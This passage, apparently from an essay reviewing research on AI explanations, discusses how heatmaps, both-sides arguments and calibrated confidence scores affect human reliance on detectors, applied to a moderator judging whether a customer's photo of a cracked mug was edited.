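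People consulted the evidence far more often in the fact-checking study, where it was one click away on the same screen. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations reduced this checking. Participants without them opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. An explanation can therefore lead people to look at less of the evidence even when it doesn't harm their decisions, which would matter more if the explanation quoted selectively.

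The task may also have influenced the result. In a pilot study, people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and stopped asking directly whether a claim was true. "Do more research" is also an easier choice than rejecting a verdict outright, and a moderator with a long queue of claims may not have the option of doing more research.

Presenting arguments on both sides is another way to make people check for themselves. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, only the group that read arguments for and against accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than the group without explanations (46.9% compared with 54.2%). It also accepted more right answers. The difference in wrong answers is only about as large as its standard error, so a larger study is needed to confirm it.

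Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar approach for medicine, in which a language model presents the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. They propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate instead of accounts of its reasoning. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strict when the reader can check the claim. If the crack casts no shadow, the moderator can use that fact whether or not the detector used it.

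A computed score can also help if it shows people when to be careful. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested four types of quality score by displaying one beside each explanation from a model that processes images and text. All four were described to users in the same words, as the AI's confidence that its explanation was accurate, but they differed in calibration. A score is well calibrated if cases marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration error accounted for about 60% of the differences in both user accuracy and over-reliance.

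Four types of score are too few to make that percentage precise, but the relationship is still much stronger than the one Nguyen and colleagues found for region scores. A plausible reason is that people have to decide whether the AI is right, and a calibrated score helps them judge that, while a region score only measures where the map is red.

### What carries over to edited photographs

Region scores are likely to predict decisions no better in image forensics. An untouched photograph has no edit mask, so a researcher can't calculate a region score for a false alarm. The scores cover only photographs the customer edited, just as Nguyen and colleagues had scores only for correctly labelled pictures. If the detector wrongly flags a real crack, the heatmap may well be red over the crack, as it would be over a painted one. A method could have perfect overlap on every edited photograph and still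 not help the moderator recognise an honest customer.

None of the experiments on dogs, meals or exam problems used photographs edited to deceive people. The adversarial dog pictures were altered to fool the network. The forensic studies tend to measure either region scores or people's decisions, but not both. Kuturin and colleagues scored fifteen heatmap methods against edit masks but recruited no moderators. Boyd and colleagues measured people's decisions, but image generators produced their fake faces whole, so there was no edited region to compare a heatmap with.

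The evidence on trust applies more directly. In the British deepfake experiment, visual explanations raised trust and accuracy without improving appropriate reliance, as one would expect from the other studies. The evaluators' preference for machine-written explanations in *XPlainVerse* is therefore no reason to assume that moderators would decide better with them.

How well the remedies transfer depends on what the moderator can check. She can check a claim about a shadow more easily than the exam participants could check their explanations, but she has no such advantage with a claim about a frequency spectrum. She also lacks the independent documents used in the fact-checking study. The closest substitutes would be the seller's own photograph of the mug, an enlarged view of the crack, or a second picture from another angle. The marketplace might also help by showing her the nearest examples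 of genuine and painted cracks side by side. The results on dog breeds suggest that this would work for crude edits but not for good ones, because she couldn't see how those differ from a real crack.

An explanation that argues both sides might read: "The crack casts no shadow, which suggests an edit. Its edges are as soft as the rim beside it, which suggests a real crack." This gives her two details to check and makes it harder to accept the verdict without thinking. It could also make her hesitate over obvious fakes, because a language model told to defend a photograph will find some argument for it. On the exam problems, people who read both sides accepted 67.7% of the right answers, while those who read only the argument in favour accepted 74.0%. If moderators also accepted fewer correct "fake" verdicts, the marketplace would pay more refunds to dishonest customers.
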